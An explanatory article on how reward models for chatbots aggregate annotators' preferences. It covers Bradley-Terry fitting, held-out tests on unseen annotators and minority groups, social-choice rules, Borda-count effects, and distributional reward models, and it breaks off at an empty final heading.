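# Predicting unseen annotators and minority groups as evidence for an aggregate reward model

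## Reward models, held-out tests and ways of combining preferences

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's outputs by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers train chatbots using these scores because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down everything that makes an answer good. In the usual procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people known as annotators compare two responses to the same prompt. The developer fits a reward model to their choices, and the chatbot then learns to produce responses that score well.

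Annotators often disagree, but a standard reward model gives each response a single score. This score is called an aggregate reward because it represents a whole population. To support it, developers commonly show that the model predicts choices outside its training data, sometimes those of people or groups who contributed none of that data. Good predictions are useful, but whether they also support the way the model combines people's preferences is a separate question.

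### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the Bradley-Terry formula puts the probability that a person prefers A at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, each should win half the time. If A's score is 1 point higher, A should win 73% of the time, and if it is 2 points higher, 88%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that only the difference between scores affects the predictions, so a developer could add ten to every score without changing any of them. A score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and it doesn't measure how much anyone benefits.

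To build the model, developers typically take a language model pretrained on a large body of text and replace its last layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number. *RRC* (2026) calls this a discriminative reward model, as opposed to a generative one, which writes out its judgement in words. They then train the model on the comparisons to minimise a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the model scores response A 2 points above response B, the loss is 0.13 when the annotator picks A and 2.13 when the annotator picks B. The classic example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI system that came before ChatGPT and is described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Its developers asked annotators to rank four to nine responses at a time, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per ranking,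 and trained a reward model with six billion parameters on all the comparisons.

If 80 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest when the formula gives A a probability of 80%, which happens when A's score exceeds B's by ln 4, or about 1.39. For a single pair, the gap therefore reflects the fraction of annotators who prefer A, but not which annotators they are. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, compare this to inventing one user whose preferences are the average of everybody's. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't given to the reward model. In most datasets, this includes the annotator's identity. They also proved that when there are many responses, the fitted scores rank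 them by Borda count, the average share of people who prefer a response to its rivals.

*RewardUQ* (2026) lists several ways to use the finished score. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning algorithms that adjust the chatbot itself. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes N responses and the user gets the one with the highest score. With reinforcement learning, the developer maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the original chatbot. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal solution, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's score and a larger β means a weaker penalty.

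Under this formula, a large β can nearly eliminate responses that a minority prefers. If the original chatbot produced A and B equally often, and the pair has a gap of ln 4, the trained chatbot produces A 4^β times as often as B. At β = 1 the ratio is 4 to 1, the same as the split among annotators. At β = 5 it is 1,024 to 1, so the chatbot almost never produces B, even though 20% of annotators prefer it.

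### Measuring predictive fit

Predictive fit is how closely a model's predictions match choices it did not train on. The simplest measure is accuracy, the fraction of comparisons in which the model scores the annotator's chosen response higher. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts tied scores as half right, while *RewardUQ* counts them as wrong, so a model that gives every response the same score would get 50% under the first definition and 0% under the second.

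Disagreement limits how accurate a reward model can be, because no single score can match two people who choose differently. The annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time, but the limit also depends on how disagreement is spread across comparisons. If every comparison split 84 to 16, two random annotators would agree about 73% of the time, and a model that always chose the majority's answer would be right 84% of the time. If instead the annotators were unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, they would still agree about 73% of the time, but the best possible model would be right only 73% of the time. A model with 70% accuracy would be well below the limit in the first case and close to it in the second.

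Accuracy also ignores confidence, so a model that gives the chosen response a probability of 51% scores the same as one that gives it 99%. Mean squared error accounts for confidence by averaging the squared difference between each predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). An 80% prediction has a squared error of 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it does not.

Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives the first response an 80% chance, annotators pick that response about 80% of the time. The common measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins, takes the gap between the average prediction and the actual frequency in each bin, and averages those gaps, weighted by bin size. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that a model that returns the dataset's average for every input puts everything in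 one bin and gets an error of zero. With pairs in random order, a model can therefore achieve perfect calibration by answering "50%" for every pair.

### What a test can hold out

Interpreting a reward model's test result requires knowing who made the choices in the test set. Halpern and colleagues list three ways a reward model has to generalize: from the responses people judged to new responses, from the developers' prompts to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population. The ordinary test covers at most the first two, because the developer trains on some of each annotator's comparisons and tests the model's predictions on other comparisons by the same annotators.

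Barreto and colleagues call this intra-user generalisation, in contrast to inter-user generalisation, which extends to people outside the training data. They also worked out how far a model's loss in training can stray from its true loss over the population. With m annotators who give n comparisons each, the bound on the error shrinks roughly like the square root of

(W/n + B) / m

where W is how much the loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same person, on average, and B is how much the average loss varies between people. More comparisons per person wear down the W term and leave B untouched. Only more people reduce B's contribution. InstructGPT's developers hired a team of about 40 contractors, and by this reasoning a million comparisons from those 40 would still be a sample of 40 people.

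The second kind of test therefore uses unseen annotators, people none of whose choices went into training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* contains an early and much-copied design. The developers split their annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating which group was held out. Accuracy was 69.6% on annotators outside the training set and 72.4% on those inside it. The developers took this as evidence that the model had not merely fitted the tastes of particular contractors, which seems fair. But all of these contractors came through Upwork or Scale AI and had passed the same screening test, so the result shows how well the model predicts the choices of a new contractor of the same sort and is much weaker evidence about the general public.

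Small gaps of this kind are also easy to misread. *PerSPL* (2026), a method for personalised reward models, randomly split 38 users into "seen" and "unseen" halves five times. One baseline, a frozen reward model that learned from neither half, still averaged 80.3% on the seen users and 76.9% on the unseen ones. That difference must come from which users landed in each half. InstructGPT's rotation gives some protection against this, since each group is held out in turn.

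Recent papers on personalisation use "unseen" more loosely. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns a small set of basic reward functions from seen users, then uses a few choices from each new user to estimate how that user weighs them. In *PerSPL*, each unseen user supplies 12 comparisons. These tests of fast adaptation are useful if the product will collect such choices anyway, but they do not show that a model can predict people from whom it has no data.

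In the third kind of test, the developer leaves out an entire subgroup of annotators who share a trait or a pattern of preferences. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, trained a model on survey answers from some demographic groups or countries, then gave it a few answers from a group outside the training set and had it predict the rest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, gave their model only a demographic description. The model predicts whether a given person will find a text offensive, and they withheld one group for each of five traits, including Brazilians and people over 50. They compared predicted and actual verdicts group by group. Balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5, was 0.570 for groups in the training data and 0.572 for the withheld groups, but mean squared error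 rose from 0.255 to 0.310.

The same experiment therefore shows no loss in accuracy but a clear loss on another measure. Some of that loss may be noise. Wang and colleagues point out that a group's average verdict carries random variation that no model can predict, and that this variation grows as the group gets smaller. The accuracy result is also weak evidence, because a score of 0.57 is not far above guessing and leaves little room to fall. Leaving out these groups may also have been a mild test. No single demographic trait accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in how people judged the same text, and a group that mostly agrees with everyone else is easy to predict from everyone else's judgments. A harder test would leave out people whose preferences conflict with those of the rest.

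### Three rules for combining people

Even when we know every individual's preferences, we still need an aggregation rule to combine them into one score or decision. Researchers in social choice theory, a field between economics and philosophy, have long compared such rules. Three of them are enough to illustrate the issues.

Majority rule picks the option that more people prefer. It needs only people's choices, so it suits comparison data. Its weakness is that a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. In an example from Barreto and colleagues, 51% of users prefer one answer to a question and 49% prefer the other. Always giving the popular answer disappoints 49% of users every time, while giving each answer in proportion to its support disappoints everyone about half the time. The result also depends on who is asked. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with screened experts who judged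 the same responses from six language models. The two groups ranked the models identically, even though their majority verdicts often differed on individual items.

The utilitarian sum adds up everyone's gains and losses and picks the option with the largest total. Majority rule picks the same option when everyone has the same amount at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that when stakes differ, the total is highest if each vote counts in proportion to what the voter stands to gain or lose. Using the utilitarian sum therefore requires measuring each person's stake on a scale that allows comparison between people.

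A third rule picks the option under which the worst-off person does best. Economists call it maximin and associate it with the philosopher John Rawls, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* notes that Rawls meant the distribution of certain basic goods, not of utility. The rule gives the worst-off absolute priority, however much others would gain from a different option. Applying it requires knowing how well off each person would end up, not just how much each person's position would change.

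### Eighty against twenty

Suppose a population has a majority of 80 people and a minority of 20, and everyone within a group makes the same choices. The two groups agree on 75% of comparisons and disagree on the other 25%, the contested comparisons. A reward model that always predicts the majority's choice is right about all of the majority's choices and 75% of the minority's. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 75% = 95%, even though it is wrong about all of the minority's choices on contested comparisons.

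*PAFO* (2026), a method for fairer personalised reward models, starts from the premise that a model trained on everyone's data together tends to learn the majority group's preferences. Overall accuracy can hide this problem. On one dataset in *CoPL* (2025), a pooled model was 61.8% accurate overall, but its accuracy was 74.5% on pairs where users' preferences coincide and 49.9%, about chance, on controversial pairs.

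The 95% model can score well on better metrics and still predict the minority badly. Suppose it assigns a probability of 100% to the shared choice when the groups agree, and 80% to the majority's choice when they disagree. Over the whole population, its calibration is perfect and its mean squared error is only 0.04. But whenever the groups disagree, it assigns an 80% probability to an option that no one in the minority chooses.

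Harder held-out tests may also fail to expose the problem. The model scores 95% both on new comparisons from the same 100 people and on new people drawn from the same population in the same proportions. If the developer then removes the minority from the training data and trains only on the other 80 people, the model scores 75% on the minority, the same as when their choices were included. The developer could truthfully report that the model does as well on an unseen minority as on a seen one.

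The obvious remedy is to report accuracy on contested comparisons for each group, and to let the model take account of who is choosing. But if the chatbot must give everybody the same answer, somebody has to combine the predictions, even if the model predicts every person's choices perfectly. Suppose that on one contested comparison, each majority member gains 1 from the majority's option instead of the minority's. The table shows which option each rule for combining preferences selects, for two sizes of loss to the minority. For the worst-off rule, we assume that everyone would be equally well off under the minority's option.

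| Rule | Each minority member loses 6 | Each minority member loses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Majority's option (80 votes to 20) | Majority's option (80 votes to 20) |
| Utilitarian sum | Minority's option (120 against 80) | Majority's option (80 against 40) |
| Best outcome for the worst-off | Minority's option | Minority's option |

The utilitarian verdict flips when the loss per minority member passes 4. But in both columns 80 people pick one option and 20 pick the other, so a perfect predictor of choices gives the same output for each, and a utilitarian cannot use it to determine which case is real. Choices also do not reveal how well off the two groups are relative to each other, which the worst-off rule depends on. If the minority would be 10 units better off than the majority under the minority's option, the majority members become the worst-off and the rule picks the majority's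 option in both columns.

How consistently a person chooses can show how much they care, but only if consistency tracks caring on the same scale for everyone. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone with 6 at stake would pick their preferred option 99.8% of the time, and someone with 2 at stake only 88% of the time, so enough repetitions of the same kind of choice would separate them. But people will reliably prefer a correctly spelled answer to a misspelled one without caring very much. Pooling people's choices makes the problem worse, because, as Halpern and colleagues show, two populations can produce identical vote shares and still differ in their total gains and losses, even when each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula. Social choice theorists use a ratio called distortion to measure how badly a rule can miss the best total in such conditions.

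### From predicted choices to a justified aggregate

An argument that starts from a held-out test and ends with a defence of an aggregate reward has to pass through four steps.

1. Choices predicted. The model matches choices outside its training data, made by known annotators, unseen annotators or an absent subgroup.
2. Preferences known. Those choices reveal what people want, including whatever the rule needs to know about stakes or levels of well-being. Trouble can start early here. InstructGPT's annotators judged answers to prompts that other people had written, and its developers conceded that an annotator could misread what the user wanted.
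3. Rule chosen. Somebody picks an aggregation rule and has a reason for it. Pooled Bradley-Terry training applies a rule whether or not anybody picked one.
4. Aggregate justified. The combined score turns out to be a defensible basis for training a system that serves all of these people. Evidence for this would have to come from the combination itself, for instance from what people on both sides of a contested comparison make of the responses that the trained system gives.

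If the first step fails, the second can't rescue it, because no rule gets a reliable result from badly predicted preferences. How much a success at the first step supports the argument depends on the rule. For a developer who wants majority rule and can defend it, a perfect predictor of choices supplies all the information the rule needs, so the second step takes almost no further work. A utilitarian with the same predictor can't complete the second step, because it is impossible to tell from the choices whether the minority stands to lose 6 or 2.

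## Pooled ratings: why averaging can overrule a minority, and reward models that output a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduce the problem with pooled ratings by imagining a chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. The company trains it on feedback from customers, most of whom come from well-off families. Most customers prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give answers that mention it low scores, and the chatbot produces fewer of them. Well-off students benefit slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

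Every customer answers honestly, and the reward model predicts most of their choices correctly. Income is a hidden context because it affects the choices but the model never receives it. If 80% of customers are well off, a model that always gives the grant a low score correctly predicts 80% of the choices that involve it. As in the eighty-against-twenty example, the poorer students' losses could still outweigh everyone else's gains. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count the date, the annotator's instructions and random lapses of judgement as hidden context, and their main theorem covers all of these.

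### What a pooled fit ranks by

The theorem that pooled Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count follows from the form of the training loss. At the best fit, moving any one score up or down no longer reduces the loss, and for the Bradley-Terry loss this happens when every response a satisfies

average predicted chance that a beats a rival = average actual share of people who prefer a to a rival

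The right-hand side is a's Borda count, and the left-hand side rises with a's score, so a higher count requires a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each response any score. A real network scores all responses with the same parameters, which can make its rankings worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other.

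Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the remaining 40% rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% of the votes against each rival, so its Borda count is 0.6. B gets only 40% against A but 100% against C, for a count of 0.7. C's count is 0.2. The pooled fit therefore puts B first, although 60% of people prefer A to B. The best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, which give these predictions:

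| Comparison | Actual share | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, but each response's average is right. A's two probabilities, 42% and 78%, average 60%, as they should.

Voting theorists call A a Condorcet winner because it beats every other option head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to select such winners among the defects that RLHF inherits from Borda count. There is still a case for B, because everybody ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours such compromises, and that its critics think it rewards blandness.

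Different measures of predictive fit also favour different winners. If the three pairs are equally common, the order B, A, C correctly predicts 66.7% of choices and the order A, B, C predicts 73.3%, so accuracy favours A. The training loss favours B. It is 0.560 at the best fit, and at least 0.565 for any scores that put A level with B or above it. A more flexible model could predict each pair separately and get all three vote shares exactly right, but the developer would still have to pick a winner. From those shares, Borda count picks B, while the Copeland rule, which counts head-to-head victories, picks A. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest separating prediction from the choice of winner in this way, so that a developer could change the voting rule without retraining the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace each split vote with the majority's choice before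 training, which in effect switches from Borda to Copeland.

B's victory also depends on C being included. Without C, A wins by 60 to 40, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. B overtakes A once C makes up more than a fifth of the responses that the developer samples for comparison. Everyone in the example ranks C immediately below B, as they might if C were a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B, and chatbots produce many paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but the developer has to choose how to measure similarity.

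### The incentive to misreport

The people who prefer A can exploit C's presence without lying about A. If a little over a third of them falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda count drops below 0.6 and A wins.

Slightly less than 80% of annotators in the dataset now report preferring B to C, although all of them actually do. A model that predicts 80% for this pair fits the reports closely but misrepresents the preferences. Testing it on new comparisons or unseen annotators won't expose the error if those annotators misreport at the same rate, because the test set also consists of reports.

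*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single strategic annotator can, in the worst case, make one existing training method produce almost no benefit for the group. The annotator does this by exaggerating a preference about a feature of the responses that nobody cares about. A method under which honesty is always the best strategy removes this incentive, but with k annotators it can achieve, in the worst case, no more than 1/k of the best possible average utility. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

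Their own proposal leaves annotators a small incentive to lie in exchange for better results. It fits a separate reward model to each annotator and takes the median of the fitted parameters, so an extreme report has limited influence. The guarantee requires fairly strong assumptions, including that the system can vary each relevant feature of its behaviour independently.

These results assume that annotators care about the trained system and understand how to influence it. A contractor who labels strangers' prompts for a wage may do neither. Strategic misreporting seems a more serious worry when the feedback comes from an app's own users or from volunteer activists. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) cites earlier work on self-interested crowd workers who misreport to gain influence or payment.

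### When Borda count agrees with expected utility

Suppose from here on that everyone answers honestly. A utilitarian would like the pooled scores to rank responses by expected utility, meaning each response's average utility across people. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that they do if hidden context has the same kind of effect on every response. Specifically, the differences between a random person's utility for each response and that response's average utility must be independent across responses and follow the same distribution. Any advantage in average utility, however small, must also be enough to win more than half the votes. Noise drawn independently from the same normal distribution meets these conditions.

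The college chatbot does not, because the value of an answer about the grant depends heavily on the student's income, while the value of an answer about essay deadlines hardly does. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated a similar imbalance with responses numbered from 0 to 1. A response numbered below 0.8 was worth its own number to everybody. A response numbered 0.8 or more was worth twice its number to half the population and nothing to the other half, so its average value was still its own number. Expected utility therefore ranks response 0.9 above response 0.79. But response 0.9 has a Borda count of 0.5, while response 0.79 has a Borda count of 0.89, and the fitted scores in the simulation closely followed Borda count.

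The difference follows from another of their results, that Borda count is equivalent to replacing each person's utility for a response with its percentile among that person's own options and then averaging the percentiles. For a poorer student, an answer about the grant may be worth far more than any other, but its percentile can't exceed 100. This compression hurts people with a lot at stake. It also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to such people could be dangerous.

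Ranking by Borda count can differ from ranking by average value even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average in every pair. In one example, 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, while 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1. Everyone values C at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and most people prefer the option with the higher average in all three comparisons. B still has the highest Borda count, because it beats C by 90 to 10 while A beats C by only 60 to 40.

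A better training method can't solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two possible worlds, each with two equal-sized groups of people comparing responses A and B. A is worth 0 to everyone in both worlds. In the first world, B is worth 3 to one group and −1 to the other, for an average of 1. In the second, B is worth 1 to one group and −3 to the other, for an average of −1. People split 50–50 between A and B in both worlds, so any method that turns comparisons into a fixed ranking is wrong in at least one of them.

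Similar problems can arise without any conflict between people. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models annotators who have limited attention and rely partly on defaults, such as picking the longer answer. For any set of true rewards and any level of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly, so more data or a larger model won't show which combination is correct. However, *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) finds that anonymous comparisons do identify which way a population leans, though not what causes the disagreement.

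### Giving each response a distribution

A single number per response can hide disagreement, so a developer could try predicting a range of numbers instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues call their version distributional preference learning. Their reward model gives each response a probability distribution over possible utilities, which is meant to show how the response's value varies with the hidden context. Unlike uncertainty from having too little data, this spread should remain even with unlimited data.

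Their mean-and-variance model describes each response with a bell curve that has mean μ and standard deviation σ. When an annotator prefers a to b, the loss is

−log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Suppose a's mean is 1 point higher than b's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model gives a a 92% chance of winning. If both are 2, the chance falls to 64%. The model can therefore account for a close vote by widening the curves, whereas a standard model has to bring the two scores closer together.

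The categorical model instead spreads probability over ten evenly spaced utility levels. It treats the levels of responses a and b as independent and calculates the chance that a beats b as the probability that a's level is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. The loss has the same form as before. Unlike a bell curve, this distribution can have two peaks, so it can describe a response that half the annotators love and half hate.

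To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt r-squared, a standard statistic from regression:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

If everyone valued each response identically, the variance within a response would be zero and r-squared would be 1. A lower r-squared suggests that more of the variation comes from something missing from the model's input.

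### Helpfulness against harmlessness

To test the method, Siththaranjan and colleagues needed a dataset with a known hidden context. They used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful response in one part and the less harmful one in another. A reward model trained on both parts isn't told which criterion the annotator used. At first the models could guess it, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to elicit bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data using the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 applied the same criterion as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time. The experiment relies partly on simulated labels, and the conflict is between two sets of instructions, not two groups of people.

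The mean-and-variance model had an r-squared of 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The categorical model's figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models therefore detected the conflict between the two criteria without information about which criterion each comparison used.

The researchers then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained a safe response and a harmful one. They also measured accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons. For the distributional models, they scored each response either by the mean of its distribution or by a risk-averse rule that used the 1st percentile, so that a response scored well only if almost all of its distribution was high.

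| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, pooled data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

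Reward models with similar accuracy can handle a conflict very differently. The standard pooled model and the risk-averse categorical model differ by only 2 percentage points in helpfulness accuracy, but the standard model prefers the harmful response in 47 of the 187 pairs, and the risk-averse one in 25.

The last two rows of the table show this more clearly because they describe the same trained model. Its accuracy is 66.2% under both scoring rules, but switching from the mean to the 1st percentile more than halves how often it scores the harmful response higher. The benefit came from the new rule, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when scored by their means. The evidence for the mean-and-variance model is weaker, because its risk-averse version scored the harmful response higher in 38 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, and that difference could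 easily be chance.

Unlike ordinary accuracy tests, the jailbreak test examines the combined score directly. But it assumes that harmlessness should win, and risk aversion happens to favour that side. Elsewhere the risk-averse rule may have no clear meaning. Suppose poorer students value an answer about the Pell Grant 10 points more than an ordinary answer, while richer students value it 1 point less. If the ordinary answer is worth 0 to everyone, the grant answer's worst outcome is −1, and a risk-averse chatbot leaves the grant out. If the grant answer is worth 0 to everyone, the ordinary answer's worst outcome is −10, for poorer students, and the chatbot mentions the grant. Students would make the same choices in both cases.

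### Disagreement among real annotators

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on disagreements between people. It found diverging preferences in about 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, two datasets with several annotators per comparison. Few of these disagreements looked like simple mistakes, and more than 75% involved the length or complexity of a response, a prompt with more than one reasonable interpretation, or similar matters.

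Zhang and colleagues measured each model's accuracy and how well it could identify strongly contested comparisons. They used AUROC for the second measure, which is the probability that the model rates a random contested comparison as more contested than a random one on which people agreed, so guessing scores 0.5. On MultiPref, a standard model trained on majority votes had an accuracy of 66.3% and an AUROC of 0.458, while their mean-and-variance model had an accuracy of 66.4% and an AUROC of 0.615. The results on HelpSteer2 were similar, with an accuracy of 68.3% and an AUROC of 0.482 for the standard model, and 68.4% and 0.582 for the mean-and-variance model. These results use human labels and support the lesson of the jailbreak experiment, although an AUROC of around 0.6 still means many errors.

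The original mean-and-variance loss did much worse in this test, with an accuracy of 53.3% on MultiPref and 57.4% on HelpSteer2, not far above guessing. That loss ignores ties and treats slight and strong preferences alike. It also assumes that the utilities of the two responses vary independently, even though a person who dislikes one long answer will probably dislike another. Zhang and colleagues changed all of this at once, so it is hard to say which change helped most.

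Their model still uses a single bell curve per response. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, about 24% of responses received both low and high marks for helpfulness, which a curve with one peak describes poorly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing the distribution's shape in advance. Its reward model starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a score, using the same technique as many image generators. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can cluster around several values.

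They compared these scores with repeated human ratings. The model produced separated clusters for 37.6% of responses whose human helpfulness ratings lay within one point of each other, and for 63.2% of those with polarised ratings. Clusters were therefore more common where people disagreed, but they also often appeared where people mostly agreed. The model also learned from numerical ratings of individual responses, which contain more information than comparisons. The 32 scores still have to be combined, and by default the researchers average them, which discards the disagreement again. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the average improved the selection of responses by less than 0.4 percentage points in every setting they reported.

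### Can comparisons reveal the spread?

Learning the spread of ratings from comparisons alone is also difficult, because different spreads can produce the same choices. Suppose 60% of people prefer a to b. A mean-and-variance model can fit this equally well with a gap of 0.25 between the means and a combined standard deviation of 1, or with a gap of 1 and a combined standard deviation of 4.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Adding the same constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Neither change affects r-squared or which responses a risk-averse rule would select. But annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt would also leave every predicted choice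 unchanged. That would change r-squared, because it alters how much the means vary across the dataset. The drop in r-squared from 0.89 and 0.77 to 0.53 is still informative, since the models had the same design and similar training, but it does not prove that hidden context accounts for 47% of the variation in what people value.

Fang and colleagues propose to fix the scale with anchor labels, which concern one response at a time. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels: whether its utility reaches a lower threshold, and whether it reaches an upper one. In practice these amount to grading responses as bad, normal or good. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the shares of people who put the response above the lower threshold τ₁ and the upper threshold τ₂. Then

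σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)  and  μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people place a response above 0 and 50% place it above 1, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If only 69% place it above 0 and 50% place it above 1, the mean is still 1, but the standard deviation is 2. Two thresholds are enough because only the mean and standard deviation are unknown.

In simulations where the true means and spreads were known, the anchored model recovered both, while the model trained on comparisons alone did not. The results on real data are harder to interpret because the anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, with each source's scores cut at fixed thresholds. One judge's grade for a response doesn't show what share of people would call it good, so the learned spread may have little to do with human disagreement. Some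 of the improvement in accuracy could also come from the judge's own knowledge. With one set of anchors and MultiPref as training data, accuracy rose from 73.2% to 82.1% on the benchmark RewardBench but fell from 57.7% to 56.3% on another, PPE-P.

A fairer test would collect the anchor labels from many people and check the predicted spreads against the grades of annotators outside the training set. The method would still have to assume that "good" marks the same level of utility for everyone. A person who calls few responses good may have benefited less from them, or may have higher standards.

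## Two groups with opposite preferences: what pooled comparisons cannot reveal

Suppose half of a population likes long, formal answers and the other half likes short, casual ones. *Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, simulates this kind of conflict with two groups of annotators who have opposite preferences about five attributes of a response. A Bradley-Terry model trained on both groups' pooled comparisons gives almost no weight to any of the five.

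When one group picks response A 75% of the time, the other picks it 25% of the time, so two groups of equal size together pick it 50% of the time. The same cancellation happens on every pair, so the best pooled prediction is always 50%, and the model can produce it by ignoring all five attributes.

The model's mean squared error was 0.008 on the population's overall choices but 0.06 to 0.07 on each group's choices. Its root-mean-square error was therefore about 9 percentage points for the overall vote share and about 25 for each group's. As a second experiment gradually increased the difference between the groups, the ratio of group error to overall error rose from 1.08 to 4.32.

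An ordinary held-out test would not show this gap. The simulation can compare predictions with each group's true probabilities, but a developer usually has only individual choices. A prediction of 50% has a squared error of 0.25 whatever the annotator picks, so the test would give an error of 0.25 and accuracy of about 50% for the whole population and for each group. The developer could tell that something was wrong, but not whether the annotators had opposite tastes or had answered at random.

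The simulation shows that a pooled model can fit aggregate preferences well while fitting every group's preferences badly. The researchers built the division into the simulation, so it can't show how often real annotators divide this way. I also would not draw much from the exact ratios of group error to overall error. When the groups are equal in size and have exactly opposite preferences, more data pushes the overall error towards zero but leaves the group error unchanged, so the ratio has no upper limit.

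### Different populations, same vote share

When one group is larger, the pooled model looks better and the problem is easier to miss. Suppose 74% of choices on some pair go to response A. Everyone might pick A 74% of the time. Or 90% of people might pick A 80% of the time, while the other 10% pick it 20% of the time. Or 80% of people might pick A 90% of the time, while the other 20% pick it 10% of the time. *Position* argues that pooled comparisons can't determine both the groups' sizes and their preferences, however many comparisons the developer collects.

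If every annotator follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, pooled comparisons can show some evidence of two opposite groups. With an 80–20 split, a response's vote share could never exceed 80%, however much the majority liked it, while in a uniform population it could approach 100%. But a uniform population whose members answer at random 40% of the time would produce the same vote share on every pair, so it would have the same ceiling. A developer can therefore infer a minority from the ceiling only if they can rule out careless answers.

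The paper proposes four disclosures for research on pluralistic alignment, the effort to build AI systems that serve people with different values:

- which subgroups the annotators belong to, and in what proportions
- what the model infers about preferences within each subgroup, with its uncertainty
- how large the identification gap is, meaning how much the pooled data leave open about the subgroups
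- how the conclusions change if the assumed mixture of subgroups changes

In the 74% example, a developer who varied the assumed mixture would have to report that the minority might pick A 20% of the time, or 10%, or might not exist. Requiring that report seems useful. Reporting the actual composition and preferences of subgroups is harder, since it requires a record of who made which choice. All four disclosures concern prediction, so a developer could make them all without justifying how the model weighs one group against another.

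### Asking the same person twice

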